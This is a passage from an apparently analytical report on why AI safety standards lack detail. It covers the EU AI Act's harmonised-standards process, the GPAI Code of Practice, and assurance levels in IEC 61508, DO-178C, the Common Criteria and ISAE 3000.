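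Some of this knowledge should stay secret. Standards are published, and a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might contain part of the instructions. Developers could also train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the results worthless. A committee could avoid both problems by standardising the procedure and letting a government laboratory keep the questions secret, as an exam board does. Confidentiality is therefore a better reason for not publishing the content of tests than for having no agreed procedure.

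Participation in the committees is also uneven. Employers usually pay for the time their experts spend on standards work, which favours large companies over charities and universities. Goodman describes the European standards bodies as made up of industry representatives, who neither represent the public nor answer to it in the way that legislators do.

Poorer countries are interested in the subject. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's September debate. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. But interest does not give a country a laboratory that can test a frontier model. The leaders who called for stronger oversight that month, including those of Kenya and South Africa, asked governments to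 ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, which suggests that some regions lack it.

The concentration of knowledge explains the missing detail better than thin participation does. Thin participation mainly affects whose concerns a standard covers and whether people accept it. Wider participation might not produce more detail, since Smith lists the diversity of the European committee among the reasons for its slowness.

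### A written standard can become evidence in court

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and industry standards are often part of the evidence. Suppose a standard required 100 attempts to make a model produce dangerous instructions, and a developer made 10. After an accident, the victim's lawyer could easily argue that the developer had not taken reasonable care. Without the standard, the lawyer would have to pay experts to establish what a careful developer would have done. A company that expects to fall short therefore has a reason to keep the standard vague or prevent it from being written.

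This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it has held back AI standards. A standard can also protect a company that follows it, so the most careful developers might gain from precise requirements. Some have publicly asked for them. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a UN Security Council meeting in September that countries should establish common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use. But a company gives up little by making a general request, and the request doesn't show how strict a standard the company would accept.

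The problem could also be that companies face too little legal risk, rather than too much. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, an article on the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, reports that the interviewees saw too little incentive for companies to adopt assurance without regulation and, in particular, liability rules. The providers that the DRCF consulted thought that standards without enforceable regulation can lead to box-ticking, and that laws without standards are hard to enforce because there is no baseline.

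Car companies have both shared safety technology and hidden misconduct. Volvo designed the three-point seatbelt in 1959 and waived its patent rights, and in 1965 the UK required car manufacturers to fit seatbelts. Volkswagen's emissions scandal, which the study also discusses, shows how a company can use internal checks to hide misconduct. Incentives clearly matter, but fear of liability has the weakest evidence of the six explanations.

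### Rivalry between states

In September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission called for control of frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to develop and coordinate common standards. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and make verification possible.

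The statement stayed open to new signatories, which may be why some reports give a higher count. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China did not sign. The signatories therefore have no direct authority over most of the leading developers, but they can set conditions for selling AI in their own markets.

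President Trump responded the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). He also compared AI regulation with climate policy (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). On 23 September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation).

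The United States did reach an agreement with China on AI incidents in September, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal. Two governments can warn each other about an incident without agreeing on a common test or limit.

China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and it has led work on dozens of international AI standards. This gives American officials a reason to be wary, because if a Chinese test method became the international one, Chinese companies would already know how to pass it. Both governments might also worry that a shared test of hacking ability would reveal how well their models can hack.

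Still, the timing suggests that geopolitics is not the root cause. In 2024 the American government supported the Seoul summit and hosted the first meeting of the international network of government testers, yet the participants did not agree on common limits or a full set of tests. The American objection to global governance also does not necessarily cover voluntary standards, and ANSI, the private body that represents the United States in ISO, can keep working on those. Rivalry mainly explains why no treaty or institution makes a standard binding, and it would become a bigger obstacle if the technical problems were solved.

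### Which of these would fade with time?

Measurement should improve. The UK's National Physical Laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement, which the trade association techUK describes in *One year on* as a way to ground assurance in measurement science. Government testers are also comparing their methods on the same models. But measurement lags behind AI systems that keep changing, and progress so far has been modest. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute still found limited evidence that current assurance approaches work, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026), which focuses on the UK public sector.

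Knowledge will probably spread too, as staff change jobs and outside auditors gain experience. But the details of the most dangerous tests will have to stay secret. AI will also keep changing faster than standards unless its progress slows or standards bodies change how they work, for example by updating short annexes instead of whole documents.

Liability and geopolitics could change suddenly. After a serious accident, a court might have to decide for itself what a careful developer should have done. Companies might then prefer a written standard to an unpredictable judge. An election or a major incident could change the American position in either direction.

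The disagreement about acceptable risk would remain even with better measurement, and it would be harder to avoid. A government can put off choosing a limit while nobody can say how likely a model is to cause a disaster, but once testers can give a credible estimate, releasing the model means accepting that level of risk.

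## What happened when Europe set out to write standards for its AI law?

The European Union's AI Act is the fullest test so far of turning a law on AI safety into standards. The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and appears to have accepted only one by the end of November 2026. That standard covers how a company manages quality, not how well its AI systems must perform. By then, legislators had postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to explain. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models could follow a separate, voluntary code of practice.

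### From a broad duty to a presumption of conformity

Most of the AI Act's detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes these as systems that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no percentage.

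The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. The law contains "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in its reply to a complaint about the AI standards. For the AI Act, the process works like this:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, stating which legal requirements the standards should cover.
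2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the text. Experts join through their national standards institutes.
3. The national institutes hold a public enquiry. Anyone with a stake in the matter in a member country can comment on the draft, and the institutes vote on it.
4. JTC 21 works through the comments, and the institutes normally hold a second, formal vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
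6. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act.
7. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does the standard give a presumption of conformity.

This presumption moves the burden of proof. Without a harmonised standard, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to persuade an inspector that its own way of keeping records satisfies the Act. If the company follows a harmonised standard on record-keeping, the inspector has to show that its records fall short of the Act. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and an annex to each standard lists which clauses correspond to which articles of the Act.

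The Commission has a strong veto in this process but little control over the text. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law and point out problems but do not vote or draft. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere in technical content as long as a standard fits the law. It can, however, refuse to cite a standard. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation.

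### Why Europe did not rely on ISO/IEC standards

European bodies prefer to adopt international standards where they can, and ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management systems. The European Commission still asked for a new quality-management standard because it considered the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 "not aligned" with the Act's requirements.

The main difference is whose risk counts. ISO's general standard on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights.

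Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 500 qualified applicants a year, and its maker expects this to lead to one lawsuit costing €50,000. If the maker bought insurance against the lawsuit, its own risk would be small, but the same 500 people would still lose their chance of a job.

ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, and a conscientious company could meet a good part of the Act by following it. But the organisation decides how much weight to give those effects. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which provides the secretariat for a newsletter on JTC 21's work, reported in December 2025 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not cover all of the Act's quality-management requirements.

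### Missed deadlines and a fast track

The Commission based its first request for standards on a draft of the AI Act, before the Act became law, and gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat, the Commission then issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start that month, so companies would have had almost no time to adapt even if the committee had finished on time.

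The secretariat attributed the delay to technical complexity, the need for consensus and the many experts new to drafting standards. The Commission mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations could be right, because an expert on neural networks may never have written a standard.

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stepped in. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes two decisions. On 30 September the boards postponed all new JTC 21 projects that did not directly serve the Commission's request. On 14–16 October they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an "exceptional package of measures", meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026:

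- A small group of experts who were already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.
- If the national institutes approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the formal vote.

Some experts in the working groups raised concerns about these decisions, and the chair of JTC 21 prepared an implementation plan in response. CEN and CENELEC defended the package as temporary and pointed out that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone.

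The enquiry is a weak safeguard, however, because CEN and CENELEC said that when they skip the formal vote, they will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose a hospital points out during the enquiry that a test method doesn't work for children's scans. The committee could agree and still publish the faulty method, and companies could rely on it until the revision came out. A small drafting group could also add to the advantage large employers already have on standards committees.

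The Commission reduced one other source of delay by agreeing to assess each draft before the public enquiry, so that it would not reject a finished standard. In late 2025 it reviewed a working draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements it would need before it could give a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise".

### The Digital Omnibus

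On 19 November 2025, while JTC 21 was meeting in Copenhagen, the European Commission proposed changing the law's timetable. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of harmonised standards and other support.

Parliament and the member states kept the delay but dropped the link, so the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates. High-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement come under the duties in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, comes under them in August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, less than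 a week before the first of the old deadlines.

The link would have spared companies from duties that nobody had yet explained in detail. It would also have given companies that wanted the duties to start later a reason to slow down the committee. With fixed dates, stalling doesn't postpone the duties, but companies may have to comply before all the standards exist.

### One standard cited, most still missing

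JTC 21's working group agreed unanimously on a draft of EN 18286, the quality-management standard, on 14 October 2025. The public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. Some accounts give 19 October, but according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, that is when the Commission announced the citation.

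EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It covers governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle. CEN-CENELEC wrote that the standard "changes everything". It gives companies legal certainty on one article and lets inspectors check their procedures against an agreed text. But it is a management-system standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, so following it does not show that a product works well.

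The Commission's request covers ten areas. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, lists the main European documents as they stood in July 2026:

| Area requested | European document | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published (cited in October) |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Drafts |
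| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | Draft |
| Robustness | None listed separately | – |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change, for example when a camera lens gets dirty. In late 2025 JTC 21 planned to cover robustness and accuracy in part 2 of EN 18229. By July 2026 part 2 was about transparency, and the Luxembourg list, which includes only major documents, did not show which document now covered robustness.

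The most important gap is probably the risk management standard, which should tell a company how to decide which dangers to people it must reduce, and by how much. In late 2025 the working group was still going through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft, and hoped to finish by mid-December. The draft did not go out for enquiry until May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

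EN 18286 took exactly a year from the agreed draft to its citation. If the risk-management standard takes about as long, the Commission could cite it in spring 2027, giving companies around seven months before December 2027. A draft that entered enquiry in January 2027 would arrive too late. The later standards may also be slower, since the working group agreed unanimously on EN 18286 and the other subjects seem harder.

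### How accurate is accurate enough?

Even a complete set of standards might not set the limits the Act leaves out. Goodman predicted in 2023 that the European bodies would leave the hard value judgements open, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds that EU standardisation still typically avoids them.

Accuracy shows why a committee might do so. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 patients have a certain cancer. A tool that finds 95 of them but raises a false alarm for 990 healthy people is right in about 90% of cases. A tool that labels everyone healthy is right in 99% of cases but finds no cancer. A standard can deal with this by requiring developers to report missed cancers and false alarms separately. It is much harder to decide how many false alarms, each of which may lead to a biopsy, are worth one extra cancer found.

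The drafts on accuracy mostly cover how to measure it, which is easier than setting a pass mark. According to ETUC, the draft on computer vision defines evaluation methods and gives guidance on choosing, using and interpreting them. A parallel ISO/IEC project does the same for systems that process language. Such documents would make results comparable, but the company would still decide what counts as a pass, and an inspector or a judge might later decide too.

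*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* suggests that standards for specific tasks could go further. This seems right, since a committee working only on breast-cancer screening can ask doctors and patients what trade-off they accept. But Europe would then need many more standards, and JTC 21 has struggled to finish those for the first ten areas.

### What the wait meant for companies

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI in different sectors, including the language model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, to study how companies were preparing for the standards. They were particularly interested in start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. The study appeared in March 2025, a month before the first deadline, so the companies were preparing for standards that were not yet final.

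JTC 21 keeps its working drafts confidential, so a company with nobody on the committee could not read a draft standard until the public enquiry, which for EN 18286 came in late 2025. Until then, the company had to guess what the standard would require, either by reading the Act itself or by paying an adviser.

Compliance is likely to burden small firms most, because part of the cost is the same for every firm. If it costs €200,000 to buy and study the standards, hire an adviser and document one system, a start-up with annual sales of €1 million would spend 20% of its sales, while a company with sales of €1 billion would spend 0.02%. A clear standard should lower the cost by replacing some of the legal advice, but a dozen long standards that refer to one another could raise it again.

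The companies in the study would pay for compliance, so they have a reason to emphasise the burden. Job applicants and patients, whom the Act is meant to protect, would probably have raised different complaints.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards, and that the public could not see who the experts worked for or read the minutes of their meetings. The group had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission had replied that it held no documents containing them.

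The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them once finished. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

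The European Commission answered that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and that it protects the public by checking standards before citing them. It also pointed to its monitoring. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Her office announced two days later that she had still asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

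The complainant's point about affiliations is hard to rebut. If an expert argues for a weaker test, readers of the standard have good reason to ask whether the expert's employer would have failed the stronger one. The case for publishing full minutes is less clear, because experts may then speak less freely about weaknesses in their own products. JTC 21 could publish the list of members and a short explanation of each major decision without recording who said what.

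### The Code of Practice for frontier models

The standards in the table are for high-risk systems, not general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which have their own chapter in the AI Act. The Commission organised a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for these models. Independent experts drafted it in less than a year, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers may use the Code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

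The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The Commission could give the Code "general validity" across the EU through a further legal act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Ombudsman opened a separate inquiry in February 2026 that asked the Commission, among other things, to explain its reasoning on whether to do so.

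The part on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which could cause what the Act calls "systemic" risks, such as helping people build biological weapons. It consists of commitments, each divided into measures. Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for these risks, gives an idea of the level of detail:

- Measure 8.1 requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it.
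- Measure 8.2 requires appropriate resources for the people who have these responsibilities, including staff, money, information and computing power.
- Measure 8.3 requires the developer to promote a healthy risk culture.

This is more specific than the Seoul commitments of 2024. An inspector could check whether a company has named someone responsible for assurance. But "appropriate" resources could mean three people or three hundred, and it is hard to see how a company could fail an inspection of its culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is devoted to interpreting this one commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and supplies a detailed checklist that is closer to what an auditor would need than the measure itself.

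Europe produced the Code, a usable document for frontier models, much faster than its standards bodies produced theirs for high-risk systems, partly because the Code leaves difficult choices to developers. As with the Seoul commitments, each developer sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, although the Code also requires it to justify them.

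## How do levels of assurance work in other industries?

Engineers, security evaluators and accountants have worked with graded levels for decades. Four schemes show the main approaches. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in factories and plants, DO-178C covers software in aircraft, the Common Criteria cover the security of IT products, and ISAE 3000 covers assurance on company claims other than past financial results. In IEC 61508 and DO-178C, the level is a target for the developer and depends mainly on how much harm a failure could do. In the Common Criteria and ISAE 3000, the level describes how thoroughly an assessor looked for problems.

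### IEC 61508: from a hazard to a failure rate

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each is a range for how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The safety consultant Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, gives the ranges, which depend on how often the function has to act:

| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing each time | Needed more often or continuously: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
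|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The two columns match because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. If a relief valve has to open once a year and fails one time in 1,000, it fails about once in 10 million hours.

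Engineers assign a level by analyzing the hazards and comparing the risk without the safety function to the risk they can tolerate. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the tank will burst unless a shutdown system acts. If the plant can tolerate one burst in 20,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, so it needs SIL 3.

This calculation works only if the two failures are independent. If one power cut can both raise the pressure and disable the shutdown system, the tank will burst much more often than once in 20,000 years. Engineers often lack good figures for the hazard, and the IEC describes qualitative methods as well as quantitative ones.

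The level applies to a safety function in a particular place. IEC (2004) assigns SIL 2 to the machine with a rotating blade described earlier, and the requirement covers the switch, circuit, motor and brake together. Redmill objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump" because the same pump could be adequate in one plant and dangerous in another.

Standards have used the term "safety integrity level" (SIL) differently, so a level means little unless the reader knows which standard defines it. A 1994 guideline for car software based its levels on how hard the car would be to control after a failure. A British defence standard let designers build a SIL 4 function from two independent SIL 3 components, under strict conditions. IEC 61508 has no such rule, but Redmill once heard someone claim that under it "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3".

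The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third edition as expected in early 2027. Its part on software reached the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a project record from DPS, Albania's standards body.

### DO-178C: more checks for worse failures

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. Before its developers apply the standard, a safety assessment of the whole system determines the worst thing that a software failure could cause. This sets one of five levels. Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, lists them as follows:

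| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer has to achieve and document, such as showing that every requirement has a test. "With independence" means that the person who verifies an item did not produce it, according to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*. Ansys counts 30 objectives with independence at Level A, rather than 33. The verifier can be a colleague, so this requirement is weaker than assessment by an outside body.

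The test requirements show how the levels differ. Suppose the software must sound a warning if the aircraft is low *and* its wheels are up, but the programmer typed "or" instead of "and".

- At Level C, the tests have to run every line of code at least once. One test, with the aircraft low and the wheels up, does this. The warning sounds, as it should, and the mistake goes unnoticed.
- At Level B, each decision also has to come out both true and false. A second test, with the aircraft high and the wheels down, achieves this. The warning stays silent, again correctly.
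- At Level A, the tests have to show that each condition affects the outcome on its own. This requires a test with the aircraft low and the wheels down. The warning sounds when it shouldn't, and the tester finds the mistake.

Careful testers might find this mistake at any level, for example by working through the requirements. At the higher levels, finding it depends less on how careful the testers are.

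Rapita's list also gives maximum failure rates of one in a billion for catastrophic failures, one in 10 million for hazardous ones and one in 100,000 for major ones, which aviation engineers count per flight hour. These targets apply to the aircraft's systems as a whole. Meeting all 71 objectives does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and no realistic amount of testing could show this either.

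### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *r* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*rn*), where e is about 2.718. If *r* is 3/*n*, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would fail within *n* hours at least 95% of the time. So if a system runs for *n* hours without failing, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

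To support a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, testers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. They can run many copies at once, but even a fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 100 years, and passengers would be exposed to any failures during the test. If the software failed once, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

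Lower targets are also difficult to demonstrate. SIL 1 is the least demanding level in IEC 61508, but showing that a system meets even its upper limit of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours of failure-free operation, or 34 years. SIL 4 would take at least 34,000 years.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. If engineers fix a bug after 200,000 hours, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again. The test conditions have to resemble real use, as with the brake on the blade machine.

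For simple hardware, engineers can avoid most of this testing. They may know from decades of records how often a type of relay sticks, and can combine the figures for the relay, the motor and the brake. Software doesn't wear out, but fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or code, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions occur. Engineers usually have no table of failure rates to look up for a new program.

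The standards therefore grade the rigour of development, which an assessor can check before the system goes into service. Redmill describes SIL 1 as requiring sound basic practice, including documented and repeatable processes, thorough verification and independent assessment. The higher levels add more demanding techniques.

### Rigour is not proof of a failure rate

*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) argued that there is "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates. The techniques may well reduce faults, but nobody has shown that following the list for SIL 3 produces software that fails less than once in 10 million hours. A slide in Johnson's *Safety Integrity Levels* calls the reasoning circular: engineers use a recommended process because they cannot measure the failure rate, and then cannot measure whether the process worked.

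Bishop tested the link on a real safety-related program of 200,000 lines, whose developers followed a process that complied with SIL 1. They found 800 faults during development, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated from the trend in these discoveries that one or two dangerous faults remained when the final tests began.

He then calculated the worst failure rate that these faults could cause. Developers will probably find and fix a fault that shows up often during testing, and a fault that almost never shows up adds little to the failure rate, so the worst case lies in between. If a fault causes failures at a rate *r*, and the developers test for *T* hours and fix it as soon as it appears, its expected contribution afterwards is *r*·e^(−*rT*). This is largest when *r* is 1/*T*, so each fault's expected contribution is at most 1/(e*T*).

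The final tests lasted 1,060 hours. The formula gave a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The prediction was therefore at least 35 times worse than the level the process was supposed to deliver.

The prediction proved pessimistic. The system ran for another 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and failures of all kinds were about three to six times rarer than the formula had suggested. But 3,000 hours is only enough to claim about 1,000 hours between dangerous failures at 95% confidence, and Bishop's most optimistic estimate was 14,000 hours. The system was still acceptable because other safeguards limited the harm from its failures.

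The data came from one project, though Bishop considered them fairly typical. His point about size applies more widely because faults tend to increase with the amount of code. The same process might meet the SIL 1 target for 10,000 lines and miss it for 200,000, and a label that describes only the process wouldn't show the difference.

The rigour that the standards require does give some grounds for confidence, because a team that reviews every requirement and tests every condition will probably leave fewer dangerous faults than a team that does neither. Regulators also have to decide before millions of hours of experience exist. Redmill accepts this and objects mainly to claiming that a system has *achieved* SIL 2 because its developers followed the process for SIL 2. He recommends that suppliers report how rigorous the development was, who assessed it and how independent they were, what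 the tests found and how the product has performed in use, which can tell a buyer more than a single number.

### Common Criteria: how closely somebody looked

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, grew out of separate European, American and Canadian rules for evaluating IT security. The maker of a product, such as a firewall or a smart card, writes a "security target" that states what the product protects, against whom and under which assumptions. A laboratory then checks those claims. The seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) grade how deep the check goes:

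| Level | Official name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its description and looks for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer supplies a basic design and its own test results; the laboratory tries attacks that need only basic ability |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | More complete testing, and controls on how the developer works |
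| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A detailed design and source code; somewhat harder attacks |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design in a structured notation; attacks of moderate difficulty |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A more thorough analysis of design and code; attacks that need high ability |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical models of the design, with proofs that they match; the laboratory repeats all the developer's tests |

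A higher level gives more confidence in the claims, but the claims may be modest. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Its evaluation assumed a cooperative group of users and did not cover determined, well-funded attackers. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and other versions of Windows. This did not contradict the certificate, but a buyer who had seen only "EAL4" could easily have expected more protection. Someone choosing between an EAL2 firewall and an EAL4 firewall should read both security targets before comparing the levels.

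### Why countries now recognise only the lower levels

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a laboratory in one member country evaluates a product, that country's certification body reviews the evaluation and issues a certificate, and the other members recognise the certificate. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

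An earlier text of the arrangement from Common Criteria lets a member decline to recognise a certificate for a particular application if doing so would conflict with national law or official obligations. Recognition also covers only some assurance levels. The arrangement of May 2000 covered levels up to EAL4. The version that replaced it on 8 September 2014 covers levels up to EAL2, or evaluations that strictly follow a "collaborative protection profile", according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, Germany's information security agency. Older certificates kept their recognition. If a German laboratory evaluates a general-purpose product to EAL4 today, other members only have to recognise the work up to EAL2.

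The members narrowed recognition mainly because they wanted evaluations to be comparable between laboratories and affordable for makers. At EAL4, evaluators read the design and source code and decide where to look for weaknesses, so two good laboratories can look in different places. A foreign government can't easily tell how well either laboratory searched, and often may not see the code.

A collaborative protection profile specifies the security requirements and tests for one type of product, such as network firewalls or disk encryption, so different laboratories run much the same tests. *IEC 15408*, an online overview of the standard, describes the use of these profiles as part of a move away from assurance levels altogether.

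A drawback of this change is that laboratories using a shared profile all look for the same weaknesses, so they may all miss an unusual flaw in one product. A country can still commission a deeper examination, but the maker may have to pay for it again elsewhere. The change is probably still worthwhile for ordinary commercial products, because a buyer comparing five firewalls benefits more from equivalent tests than from deeper ones whose results can't be compared.

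### Cost, paperwork and outdated certificates

Critics of these schemes complain that evaluation is expensive, especially for small firms. Graded levels are partly a response to this. A supplier of aircraft software has to meet 26 objectives if a failure would be a nuisance, and 71 only if a failure could destroy the aircraft. But this works only if buyers ask for the right level. If every government agency asks for EAL4 because it sounds safer than EAL2, small suppliers will pay for more evaluation than anyone needs.

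Another complaint is that evaluators spend too much time on documents and too little on the product, although Common Criteria evaluators do also test the product and try to attack it. Some of the paperwork is useful, because a reviewer cannot check that a program does what it should without a written record of what that is, and developers often find their own mistakes while writing one. But developers gain much less if they write the documents after finishing the product, purely for the laboratory.

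The complaint about outdated certificates is harder to answer because a certificate covers only one version. If an evaluation takes a year and the maker releases a new version every three months, the certified version is four releases behind when the certificate arrives. Customers may then have to choose between a certified version with a known security hole and a repaired version with no certificate.

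Under the Common Criteria, the maker of a certified product can submit an analysis of the effects of small changes, and the certification body can extend the certificate without a full evaluation. For larger changes, the laboratory can reuse earlier work. Evaluators can also check whether the maker has a sound procedure for receiving reports of flaws and sending out repairs, and the 2014 arrangement recognises this check. Like a management-system certificate, the check provides evidence about the maker's process, not about the new code.

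*IEC 15408* mentions concerns that nobody controls how manufacturers make their products after certification and that no permanently staffed body monitors compliance. For example, a laboratory may examine a good firewall, but the factory may then ship one with different components.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors use a simpler scale with two levels, reasonable and limited assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) defines them in ISAE 3000, which covers many kinds of claims, such as a statement that a company complied with a law. An audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, and a less thorough "review" gives limited assurance, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). From 15 December 2026, a separate standard, ISSA 5000, applies the same two levels to sustainability reports.

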